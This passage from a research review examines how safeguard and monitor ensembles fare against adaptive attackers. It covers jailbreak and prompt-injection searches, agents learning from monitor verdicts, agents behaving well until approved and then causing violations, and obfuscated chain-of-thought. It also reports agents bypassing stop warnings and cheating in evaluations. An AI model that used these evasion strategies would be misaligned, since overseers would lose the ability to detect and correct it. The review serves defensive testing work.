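PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely on both models, but the search still got past it in 71% of the Gemini scenarios and 49% of the GPT-5 Mini scenarios. PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that the Gemini agent completed, from 74% without a detector to 39%. With PromptGuard, which resisted the search least, the agent completed 72%.

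The median query counts exclude scenarios where the search failed, but they still suggest that the detectors were more useful than the success rates imply. On Gemini, every detector raised the median above 20, so an operator who limited the attacker to 20 queries would have prevented at least half of the successful attacks. An attacker who knew about the limit might plan a different search, and could start again from another account.

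More than 500 people took part in the competition. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. The participants together succeeded in all of them, and the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

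These results show that each defence can fail, but they don't measure how well an ensemble would resist. The researchers write that their attacks also get past several guardrails combined, but they report success rates only for one defence at a time. They also deliberately set no limit on the attacker's effort. Three of the four detectors were small classifiers, much weaker than a monitor built on a current language model. An operator can reasonably conclude that a near-zero attack success rate in a test with fixed attacks provides little assurance, but not that attackers will get past a strong ensemble 90% of the time.

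### From single safeguards to a whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied the step from single safeguards to a combination. They distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when an attacker works on each safeguard separately;
- whether two safeguards both fail on the same prompt;
- how often an attacker succeeds against the assembled stack.

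In the payment example, suppose a forged invoice gets a fraud past one monitor, and a persuasive justification gets the same fraud past another. The attacker can defeat each monitor separately, but there may be no single proposal that both would approve. The identity for correlated failures applies only when both monitors judge the same proposal.

The researchers attacked each of the seven safeguards with a search that used details of how the safeguard worked and the target model's output probabilities. The search evaluated a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, and the researchers repeated it three times with different random choices. Without a safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model reduced this to 3%. A safeguard that compares the model's answers across several altered copies of the prompt reduced it to 65%, and the other five made no clear difference.

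The study found no pair of safeguards with a distinctive shared weakness. When the researchers compared which requests got past each safeguard, the results for pairs that excluded the guard model had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. Two runs of the attack against the model with no safeguards also had an average correlation of 0.62, because some requests are easier than others to get answered. No pair of safeguards exceeded that level by more than 0.03, well within the variation between runs. Zanolini's approval monitors, by contrast, clearly failed together when they read the same record.

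The correlations were even more misleading when the researchers sent all seven safeguards the same 800 prompts, which the searches had produced. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe correlated perfectly, but only because neither blocked anything. Two others blocked fewer than 5% of the prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend including the undefended model in the comparison to detect this, since a safeguard whose results match that model's adds no protection on those prompts.

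A high block rate does not show that a monitor stops successful attacks, either. On a second target, Llama-2-7b-chat, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts but hardly reduced the number of successful attacks, because almost everything it blocked would have failed anyway.

Finally, the researchers attacked whole combinations and compared the results with an estimate based on separate tests of each member. The estimate counts a request as vulnerable only if the attacks on every member succeeded.

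| Combination on Vicuna-7B | Estimate from separate tests | Measured attack success | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Four different pairs | 59% to 67% | 66% to 76% | 65% to 73% |

The difference for all seven is too small to mean anything. In the other five combinations, attackers succeeded more often than estimated, and none of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. On Llama-2, six safeguards let through 6.3% of attacks, compared with an estimated 1.3%.

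Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but chance in the search can explain most of it for the pairs. A search that fails on a request might have succeeded with different random choices. The estimate requires every separate search to succeed, so each additional search gives it another chance to miss a vulnerable request. Consider two runs against a model with no safeguards at all. Each succeeds 74% of the time, and their results have a correlation of 0.62, so both succeed on

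0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 ≈ 0.67

or 67% of requests. Two safeguards that did nothing would therefore produce a gap of about 7 percentage points, and the measured gaps for the four pairs were 6.7 to 8.7 points. The effect grows with the number of searches, so it probably explains much of the gap for the six safeguards too. A developer should still avoid the estimate, because it is too low whatever the reason, but these figures do not show that the safeguards weakened each other.

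The evidence that safeguards interact is much better for harmless prompts. These involve no search, and the full stack refused them far more often than expected from separate tests of the safeguards. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or its answers, so together they can cause refusals that none of them causes alone.

### A guard that depends on the attack

The guard model was the only safeguard that substantially reduced attack success, so a developer would naturally build the stack around it. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tried a second attack, in which a language model read the target's replies and revised its attempts. This attack evaluated a median of 24 candidates per request, a thirtieth of the first attack's budget. It succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first attack.

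The second attack succeeded only 22% of the time even with no safeguard, so the guard stopped very little of what this attacker could do. The true reduction may be somewhat larger, because attacks on defended models started from the results of the undefended search and so had more search in total. But the guard's apparent strength clearly depended on the first attack. Nearly all of the seven-member stack's protection came from the guard, so the 2.3% attack success rate measured against the stack probably depended on the first attack too.

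This also shows that one adaptive attack is not enough to establish robustness. The first attack drew on knowledge of the guard and on its verdicts, and tried hundreds of candidates. It still made the guard look much more robust than a different attack with a small budget did.

The study's percentages should not be applied to current systems. Both target models date from 2023 and have about 7 billion parameters, and the study covers only single-message attacks. The researchers chose Vicuna because it is easy to attack, and they could not measure how safeguards fail together if attacks almost never succeeded. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time without safeguards, and the seven-member stack stopped all 300 attacks.

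### Feedback, prior knowledge and extra attempts

Adaptive attackers usually know more about the defence than static ones, make more attempts and observe the results. An operator could address these differences by, respectively, keeping the design secret, limiting attempts or revealing less after each one. Most of the comparisons above do not show which remedy would help, because the attackers differ in several ways at once.

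Jain and colleagues ran the best test of whether adaptive attackers succeed only because they get more attempts. They gave every attacker 15 attempts, on three scenarios, with two models as attackers and two as targets. Some attackers could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies, and others could see neither. The attackers with this history succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, or 11 if we exclude two runs in which the target approved code that the attacker had actually repaired. Those without it never succeeded, even though they had the same number of attempts.

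However, the control does not fully isolate the effect of feedback. An attacker that cannot see its earlier attempts may keep sending nearly the same text, so some of the benefit may have come from avoiding repetition. A third group that saw its earlier attempts but not the replies would separate the two effects. The three scenarios are also a small, selected sample.

Memory can help the defender as well. In another experiment on three scenarios, attacks succeeded 57.4% of the time when the target treated each attempt as new, and 31.5% of the time when it could remember the earlier ones. An ensemble that judges each attempt separately lacks this advantage.

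The clearest evidence on how much an attacker's prior knowledge matters comes from Nasr and colleagues' attack on MELON, a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its actions. On Llama 3.3 70B, their feedback-guided search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of the defence and 95% of the time with a full one. Secrecy therefore provided only limited protection.

Kanwat's search that used scores succeeded on 47 of 50 items, and the one that didn't succeeded on 4, but this difference can't be attributed to scores alone. The search with scores could also draw on 500 additional texts, and every one of its successful attacks used one of them. We can't tell from the experiment how well it would have done with the same texts and no scores, or with scores and only the original texts.

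The benchmark and the guard study also gave attackers more detailed feedback than an ensemble needs to disclose, with full replies in one case and numerical scores in the other. The closest evidence on attackers who see only the joint verdict is still the simulation by Sun and colleagues, in which flags had no consequences.

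## What changes when the attacker is the monitored AI agent?

A monitored agent submits proposals as part of its job and usually has to learn the outcome of each one to carry on, whereas an outside attacker has to find a way to submit attempts and observe the results. But the agent's operator can log everything the agent does and cut off its access.

### How feedback reaches an agent

The table uses the payment example to show six ways in which an agent can learn about a monitor.

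| Channel | Example | How far the lesson carries |
|---|---|---|
| Refused action | The payment does not go through | To the end of the run |
| Warning | A notice tells the agent to stop, but the run continues | To the end of the run |
| Retry | The agent changes one field and the payment passes | To the end of the run |
| Records from earlier runs | A log lists the payments that ended last week's runs | To every run that can read the log |
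| Messages from other agents | Another agent reports which payments are going through | To every agent that receives the message |
| Reward in training | Flagged payments lower the model's score | To every future copy of the model |

An agent that retries can learn more by comparing the two verdicts than from either one alone. If two proposals differ in a single field and only one passes, the agent has learned that the field matters. An agent that receives only a warning can still use what it has learned. In a test by the security company Irregular, agents reached restricted data in 107 of 120 runs despite warnings, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*.

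Monitors that read a model's internal activations may also be vulnerable to this kind of learning. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) found in *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* that a model could use earlier verdicts to evade such monitors after being trained to do so, but unmodified models failed when asked to.

Agents that run at the same time can message each other about what they learn. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of July 2026* (2026), a monthly digest of safety research, describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents coordinated to break into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat in a cybersecurity evaluation. Agents that can coordinate an attack could presumably also tell one another which attempts the monitor flagged.

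An agent may know about a monitor before its first attempt because its training data described the monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reproduces an experiment by Haskins and colleagues, who trained a customer-support model to conceal product defects and then trained it on documents describing a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. The model kept concealing defects, but the monitor caught it much less often. In the reproduction, the monitor detected 39.5% of the deceptive runs.

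### Linked attempts and shared lessons

An operator who runs the agent on its own systems knows which attempts came from that agent. That removes the main difficulty with suspending accounts, which is that an outside attacker can open new ones.

However, copies of an agent can share what they learn. Suppose an agent is looking for the secret payment limit from the earlier example, which takes 20 verdicts if each one halves the range, and the operator ends a run at its first flag. About half of the attempts are flagged, so a run gets two verdicts on average. The next run has to start again with a million possibilities unless it can read a record of earlier attempts. With that record, it continues where the last run stopped, and about ten runs are enough to find the limit.

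Ending a run therefore gives little protection unless the operator also controls what later runs can read. A query budget also has to cover all the copies together, because a limit of three flags per run lets 100 copies with a shared memory collect 300 flags.

### An agent that waits for approval

An attacker can avoid flags during a test by behaving normally until it ends. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, calculated how much harm this strategy makes possible.

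In Singh's model, a tester observes a system over a series of trials and approves it after seeing enough good results. Approval is final, and the tester ignores everything afterwards. The attacker can see when approval happens and still has access to the system then. It does nothing before approval, so everything the tester can observe has the same probabilities as it would with no attacker.

The proof compares two systems, one with a waiting attacker and one without, and gives both the same random events. They behave identically until approval, so the tester approves both at the same trial, S. After that, the attacker causes a violation on each trial with probability v. If there are n trials in total, the expected number of violations after approval is

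v × E[max(n − S, 0)]

where E stands for the average over all the ways the test could go. For example, if approval always comes after 20 of 100 trials and v is 50%, the attacker causes 40 violations. The proof never uses the tester's method, so the result also holds for testers who adapt their questions or choose them at random.

A longer test delays approval but doesn't make later operation any safer. Suppose approval permits H further tasks, a system with no attacker has a violation rate of p, and the tester approves such a system with probability at least 1 − γ. The attacker can then add at least

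H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

violations on average. With 1,000 tasks, v = 50%, p = 1% and a 95% chance of approval, that is about 466 additional violations. Changing the test cannot lower this minimum unless the tester also approves fewer good systems.

The theorem no longer applies if the operator can revoke approval, keeps inspecting the system or cuts off the attacker's access. It also requires the attacker to reproduce everything the tester can see. An agent hiding its intentions from a tester with access to its activations would need normal-looking activations as well as normal behaviour.

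Singh also tested whether an attacker has to be told when approval happens. In AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents that use software tools, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna decided before each task whether to interfere with a banking agent. It knew the approval rule but couldn't see the test results or when approval happened. Each time, it received a hint about whether the test was still running. The hint was right 80% of the time, so it carried at most 0.28 bits of information. The model's average estimate of the probability that approval had already happened was 0.07 during the test and 0.74 afterwards. With random hints, the averages were 0.14 and 0.49.

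Informative hints raised the number of violations after approval from 1.41 to 2.07 per run, a difference of 0.67 with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 1.07. Some outcomes were missing, and if all of them had gone against the hypothesis, the difference would have been 0.28 and the interval would have included zero. In a later batch of 46 comparisons with no missing outcomes, the difference was 0.93.

The interference itself worked. In a separate experiment, Singh continued each of 48 test histories that had ended in approval, both with and without interference. Violations occurred on 96 of 192 tasks with interference and on none of 191 without it. In a simulation of cooperating robots, an attacker who waited for approval produced commands that brought the robots too close together in 34 of 36 later episodes. Without an attack, this happened in 9 of 40.

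### Monitoring after approval

The obvious remedy is to keep monitoring and let the monitor stop the agent permanently. Singh tested this remedy against an attacker that received more feedback than any ensemble needs to give.

The monitor compares an acceptable violation rate of 5% with 24 other rates, spaced evenly between 5% and 100%. For each of the 24, it calculates how many times more likely the results so far are under that rate than under the 5% rate. It averages the 24 ratios and permanently stops the agent when the average reaches 20. A violation on the first task raises the average from 1 to 10.5, and a second violation on the next task raises it to about 138, which ends the run. A first task without a violation lowers the average to 0.5. If the true rate never exceeds 5%, the monitor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever stopping the agent.

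The attacker, again gpt-5.6-luna, was given the exact rule and, before each task, the current average. It was also told that a run had up to 24 tasks, that interference succeeded about half the time, and which earlier tasks had ended in a violation. The table compares this monitor with no monitor and with a simpler version that considers only one higher rate, 50%. Each row covers 48 runs, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

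| Monitor | Runs stopped | Tasks executed per run | Violations per run | Violations per executed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24.00 | 12.00 | 0.50 |
| Average over 24 rates | 45 | 12.21 | 3.81 | 0.31 |
| One rate of 50% | 38 | 16.69 | 4.71 | 0.28 |

The first monitor reduced violations by 68%, but the agent executed only about half as many tasks. At the unmonitored rate of one violation every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. By this estimate, shorter runs account for 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided, and the attacker's greater caution accounts for the other 2.3. The simpler monitor allowed 0.90 more violations per run but also 4.5 more tasks, so an operator who values the tasks highly might prefer it.

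Neither monitor stopped any of 48 runs in which nobody interfered. Those runs contained no violations, so they were an easy test for false alarms.

The result shows that a monitor can give useful protection without keeping its rule or scores secret. In the simulation by Sun and colleagues, an attacker learned to get past defences from joint verdicts alone, and being blocked did not make its later attempts harder. In Singh's trial, each violation used up part of an allowance that the attacker could rebuild only slowly, through good behaviour.

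Singh also proved a limit that holds for any attacker, however much it learns. Over H tasks, with the settings used in the trial, the number of violations cannot exceed 5% of the tasks executed by more than

√(½ × H × (ln(H/0.05) + 4.75)) + 1

For 24 tasks, this limit is about 12.5 violations, which is not useful because the attacker caused only 12 with no monitor. The limit becomes useful with more tasks. For 10,000 tasks, it is about 792 violations, while an unmonitored attacker who succeeds half the time would cause about 5,000.

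In these trials, Singh gave an adversarial goal to an outside model, not to the monitored agent, which ran on the older gpt-4.1-mini. The outside model was also not the strongest possible attacker, since Singh calculated that an ideal planner would have caused 5.62 violations per run against the first monitor.

The monitor in the trial received a correct verdict on whether each task had ended in a violation. A real ensemble that misses some violations would stop the agent later, and it might never stop an attacker who found a kind of violation that every member misses. Singh has not released the code or the records, so other researchers cannot yet check the results in detail.

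### Training as repeated feedback

In reinforcement learning, developers let a model attempt tasks, score the results and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a flag from the monitor lowers the score, the monitor's verdicts affect how the parameters change.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its runs, and the monitor catches 90% of those runs. Training that eliminates only the flagged behaviour reduces misbehaviour to about 1.1% of runs, but the monitor catches none of what remains. If this undetected misbehaviour also earns a higher score than honest work, further training will make it more common.

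In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied what happens when developers penalise a model because a monitor has flagged its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The penalty can teach the model to keep misbehaving while its reasoning shows fewer signs of it. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) cites four further studies in which training against a monitor made models harder to monitor.

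The same paper shows that a penalty isn't necessary. The researchers trained three models with rewards that did not match what the prompts asked for, and the models learned to score well without doing the intended task. A monitor that read their reasoning flagged only 18% of these runs on average. The researchers attribute this to models discussing their prompts in their reasoning, but not necessarily the behavior that training rewards.

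In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), the monitor judged a model's reasoning accurately when the model was rewarded only for solving arithmetic problems. When the researchers added a reward for making the monitor reject the reasoning, the model learned to get almost all of it rejected. This was a toy task with an explicit reward for fooling the monitor, so the result doesn't show that training usually has this effect.

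One precaution is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the reasoning may then still show things that training discourages in the model's outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

Such a rule can fail in practice. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models. The safety organisation Redwood Research examined the company's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with the analysis (*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*). More generally, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to make models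 meaningfully harder to monitor.

Hiding the agent's reasoning from graders protects only the monitors that rely on that reasoning. Graders still score outputs and actions, so training can still teach the agent to evade monitors that check outputs and actions for the same faults the graders penalize.

### Ensembles of reward models

Researchers had already tried ensembles as a defence against this pressure. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its score as the reward in training. If the reward model overrates some kinds of answer, the trained model will learn to produce them. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), trained several reward models and combined their scores cautiously. One of their rules lowered the reward when the models disagreed, and another used only the lowest score (*Mitigating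 Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, 2025).

Two months later, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues reached a more guarded conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models from five separate runs of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. On ordinary test data, the models were almost equally good. The 25 mid-sized models for rating summaries agreed with human preferences about 69% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

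Ensembles of five reward models beat single reward models, and they worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. The members still shared errors, which training then amplified. Models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants trained to be helpful overused stock formats.

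Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, worked out how much shared error limits an ensemble. Suppose that J judges score an answer, that each judge's error has variance σ², and that the average correlation between their errors is ρ. The variance of the ensemble's average error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ × (J − 1)/J)

If ρ is 0.5, five judges are worth only 1.67 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

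The researchers then considered a model that generates K answers and keeps the one with the highest average score. Apart from any constant bias in the judges, the score overstates that answer's true quality by an average of at most √(2 × V × ln K), where V is the variance above. The table gives this maximum for normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers tried | One judge | Five judges, ρ = 0 | Five judges, ρ = 0.5 | Unlimited judges, ρ = 0.5 |
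|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 4.1 | 3.7 |

With five judges, raising the correlation from 0 to 0.5 triples the variance. This increases the maximum as much as cubing the number of answers would, for example by going from 100 answers to 1,000,000.

The bound also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the judges' average error on each new answer stays centred on zero and no more variable than before, regardless of the earlier answers and scores. A model that has learned which answers the judges overrate breaks this condition, so a developer who trains against the ensemble for a long time should not take reassurance from the table.

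Afrin and Shihab also proved that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. If every judge gives an answer 0.9, the answer may deserve 0.9, or it may deserve 0.4 and every judge overrated it by 0.5. The scores are the same in both cases. A developer therefore needs an outside check on quality, such as a program that tests whether the answer is correct.

### Ability and tendency

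A model that can learn from verdicts may never use them to evade a monitor unless someone tells it to. Most of the evidence concerns ability. The attacker in Singh's trials was told to cause violations, Jain and colleagues told their models to attack, and Keenan and colleagues had to train a model to evade. Ability also has limits. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that current reasoning models have difficulty controlling what they write in their reasoning.

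There is less evidence about agents' tendency to behave this way, and much of it concerns rule-breaking in general. Irregular's *Emergent cyber behavior when AI agents become offensive threat actors* warns that agents can decide to carry out offensive actions without being told to. The UK's AI Security Institute found that every model it tested sometimes tried to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. The institute counts any out-of-scope or prohibited action in pursuit of the task as cheating, so these figures do not show whether the models used feedback to avoid detection.

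Training may strengthen such a tendency. The July digest also reports an experiment in which researchers implanted beliefs about what graders reward and found that OpenAI's o3 followed its grader more and more closely during reinforcement learning.

Irregular's test comes closest to showing unprompted learning from a monitor, because nobody told the agents to get around the control. However, the company chose a setting with few safeguards, and the restricted data offered a shortcut to the assigned task. The results are good evidence that some capable agents will treat a warning as an obstacle and use it to find another way to finish their work. They do not show that agents seek to escape oversight for its own sake, or how often agents with ordinary safeguards would behave this way.

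## How should an ensemble be tested against an attacker who learns?

An attack's success rate depends on what the attacker knows, what it observes and how many attempts it makes, so a tester has to specify all three before measuring it. A company could test the three-monitor payment ensemble in five steps.

1. Set the false positive rate. Run the ensemble on ordinary payments, adjust the thresholds until it blocks an acceptable share, such as 1%, and confirm the rate on new payments. With 10,000 of them, an observed rate of 1% has a 95% interval of 0.8% to 1.2%. Then leave the ensemble unchanged. An ensemble that blocks everything stops every attack, so a comparison of two ensembles is fair only if they block the same share of harmless payments.
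2. Write down the attacker's prior knowledge, its feedback and its query budget, both in total and in flagged attempts.
3. Attack the assembled ensemble, because separate attacks on its members do not show how often one proposal gets past all of them. Run the same attack with the monitors switched off as well, to check that it can succeed at all.
4. Repeat the search for many attack goals and from new random starting points, erasing whatever the attacker learned between runs.
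5. Plot the share of goals achieved against total attempts, and again against flagged attempts, instead of reporting one figure.

For the second step, *CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) defines four levels of prior knowledge an attacker may have. At the lowest, the attacker knows little or nothing about the detector. At the second, it knows some details, such as which features the detector uses, and can query the detector. At the third, it also has full knowledge of the model, and at the fourth, it knows any defences around the model as well. Zhang, Liu and Dong tested 12 detectors of malware, spam and network intrusions, and found that combining detectors did not reliably make them more robust to adaptive attackers.

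### A budget that reverses the result

A study of a different kind of defence shows how much can depend on the second step. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. To stop competitors from copying its model this way, a company can alter the model's answers so that students learn less from them. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, re-tested one such defence. Its developers had assumed an attacker who asked each of 5,231 mathematics questions once. Under that assumption, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. When Libon and colleagues allowed twice as many queries as questions, the student recovered almost all of its accuracy at the three weakest of five settings.

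They conclude that changing the query budget alone can move the result from 40% to a few percent. This overstates the budget's effect, because their attacker also cleaned up the answers before training on them, and that alone recovered much of the loss without extra queries. Still, accuracy rose consistently as the budget grew, and the only justification for the original budget was the size of the dataset.

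Libon and colleagues suggest giving the attacker at least as many queries per question as an honest user needs on average, since the defence makes some answers wrong and honest users have to ask again. The same reasoning applies to monitors. If an operator lets agents retry a blocked payment five times because of false alarms, a test that gives the attacker only one attempt is too easy to pass.

They also recommend testing a defence through the interface customers will use. One extra input option, which some providers offer and others have removed, raised the student's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. A company should therefore repeat the test whenever it changes what its payment system accepts or returns.

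### Isolating the effect of feedback

To find out how much the verdicts help the attacker, the tester runs the same attacker on the same goals with the same budget and changes only the feedback. In each run, the attacker sees either no verdict, the joint verdict, the members' verdicts, or scores.

In all four conditions, the attacker should see its own earlier attempts, so that the tester does not credit the verdicts with a benefit that comes from memory. The attacker also must not learn the outcome from anything other than the verdict. In the condition with no verdict, a simulated payment system can confirm every payment while the tester records what the ensemble would have decided.

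The figures in this table are invented. Each row represents 200 independent runs and gives the share that achieved their goal within the budget.

| Feedback (invented results) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 3% | 9% | 14% |
| Joint verdict | 1% | 4% | 16% | 41% |
| Member verdicts | 1% | 6% | 38% | 72% |
| Scores | 1% | 9% | 43% | 74% |

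The first column should be the same in every row, apart from chance variation, because no attacker has received feedback before its first attempt. A large difference would mean the conditions differ in a way the tester did not intend.

In the top row, success rises from 1% to 14% through additional attempts alone. After 1,000 attempts, the joint verdict adds another 27 percentage points. After 100 attempts, member verdicts add 22 points over the joint verdict alone, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 30. This company would therefore have good reason to hide which monitor flagged a payment. Scores add another 5 points, but the interval runs from about −5 to 15, so the test is too small to show whether they help.

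The company could also compare limits on feedback with limits on attempts. Showing scores but allowing only 10 attempts would protect this ensemble about as well as hiding every verdict and allowing 1,000. The attacker succeeds 9% of the time in the first case and 14% in the second.

Comparisons between attempt budgets are approximate if every figure comes from a search planned for 1,000 attempts, because the attacker may spend its first attempts exploring. The tester should run a separate search for each budget that matters. If the company suspends accounts at the third flag, the tester should also use an attacker who knows this and tries to avoid flags.

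Using the same attacker for every kind of feedback isolates the effect of the feedback, but it can make joint verdicts look safer than they are, because an attacker designed to follow scores may make poor use of a yes or no. The tester should also try to build the best attacker for each kind of feedback, with equal effort for each, and report those results separately.

### What zero successes prove

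Suppose that none of 300 attempts gets through. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. It equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If all 300 attempts in a test fail, the upper 95% limit on the attacker's success rate is about 1%, because a higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. (A two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end, gives an upper limit of 1.2%.) When no attempt succeeds, the one-sided limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts. If the true rate were 1%, an attacker making 300 more attempts of the same kind would still have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

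The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but each attempt in an adaptive search builds on the last. If the 300 attempts came from ten searches of 30 attempts each, the tester has only ten independent results. If all ten searches fail, the upper limit on the success rate of a 30-attempt search is 26%.

Even if many attempts fail, the limit they place on the attacker's success rate applies only to attempts drawn in the same way, not to a better attacker's. For example, Kanwat's guard model withstood one search on most items but failed against a stronger search.

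Attackers may also improve between testing and deployment. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, studied a player who tests a strategy in practice games and must then decide whether it will still work in the next game. The opponent also learns from the practice games. An operator who tests an ensemble against attackers who see its verdicts is in a similar position.

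If the player stops as soon as the results look good enough, an opponent who sees the same results knows when the player will stop and can change its own play immediately afterwards. Lyu and Xu proved that no stopping rule based only on the results can both approve strategies that still work and reliably reject those that have just stopped working. The attacker in Singh's model exploited the same weakness by waiting for approval. The stopping time therefore has to depend partly on a random number that the opponent cannot see.

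Even then, the number of practice games grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable probability of approving a strategy that no longer works. This is true even if the opponent never changes, because the player cannot know that in advance. If the player knew the opponent would never change, the number would grow with log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 5% to 1% therefore takes about 5 times as many games, instead of about 1.5 times.

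### When developers reuse a test

Developers also learn from feedback. If they repeatedly test and adjust an ensemble using the same cases, it may improve on those cases but not on new ones.

An extreme example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, half of them attacks, and a developer tries out monitors that flag cases at random. The developer could keep the monitor with the best score, or reverse the verdicts of every monitor that scored below 50% and then combine all the monitors by majority vote. The table gives the expected test scores.

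| Random monitors tried | Best single monitor | Majority vote after adjustment | Either one on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Each monitor has a tiny accidental advantage on these 1,000 cases, and the vote adds the advantages together. Real monitors are better than random, but a developer who sets their weights from repeated test scores runs the same risk.

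*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains the general problem. A holdout set, data the developer keeps back for testing, gives a fair estimate only if the design does not depend on it. Once a score on that set has influenced the design, the usual guarantees no longer apply.

Machine-learning competitions have the same difficulty, because participants can submit many entries and see each score on a public leaderboard. According to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015), the error of ordinary leaderboard scores can grow with the square root of the number of submissions, k. If the participant had fixed all the entries in advance, the error would grow only with the square root of log k. At these rates, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the error by 10 in the first case and by 1.4 when the entries are fixed in advance.

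Their remedy limits feedback by having the leaderboard show a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeat the old one. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the displayed score can improve only about 20 times, however many entries the participant submits. For k entries and a test with n cases, the error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3).

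Dwork and colleagues show why short answers help, using the same kind of counting that Głuch and Urbanke used for attackers. If what the developer has learned from the test fits into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible histories, and so at most 2^k designs the developer might test next. If each design has a probability of at most β of getting a misleading score, the probability that the developer's chosen design gets one is at most 2^k × β.

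For example, suppose a test has 5,000 cases and a score is misleading if it is wrong by more than 5 percentage points. A standard bound gives a β of about 3 in 100 billion. After 25 pass-or-fail results, the chance that the next score is misleading is at most 0.1%. With only 1,000 cases, β can be 1.3%, and the limit rises to 43% after five results.

They also designed a method that gives the developer more detail when needed. The developer works on a training set and asks whether a result also holds on the holdout set. If the two sets agree, the method only confirms the result. If they disagree, it returns a number with random noise added. The number of questions the method can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of that size.

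Pooling results weakens such protections. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that if a participant holds several accounts, the test set must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams that tune one ensemble and share their scores would presumably cause the same problem.

These bounds describe the worst case, which may be rare. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in real submissions to a Kaggle competition, and their method's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's.

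Developers can fit an ensemble to the habits of an adaptive attacker, even though that attacker produces new attacks in each test. A company should therefore reserve at least one method of attack for the final test and tell the developers only whether the ensemble passed. The developers can learn what to repair from tests with other attackers during development.

### Keeping the findings from the agent

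When the attacker is an AI agent, it may also learn from the people testing it. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends "silent monitoring", in which a monitor receives records of the agent's actions through a one-way channel and shows its findings only to the human evaluators. The monitor does not question the agent, change the agent's inputs or rewards, or store findings where the agent could read them.

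A tester can do this and still deliberately show the agent verdicts. The ensemble under test returns exactly the feedback the condition specifies, while a separate silent monitor records what the agent does and whether it achieves its goal.

The drawback is that the findings do not correct the agent, so evaluators must decide in advance when to intervene. Lu would stop a run if it could affect real systems or people, if it exceeds agreed limits, or if evaluators can no longer monitor it adequately. The agent must also have no access to records of stopped runs, since it could learn from them in later runs.

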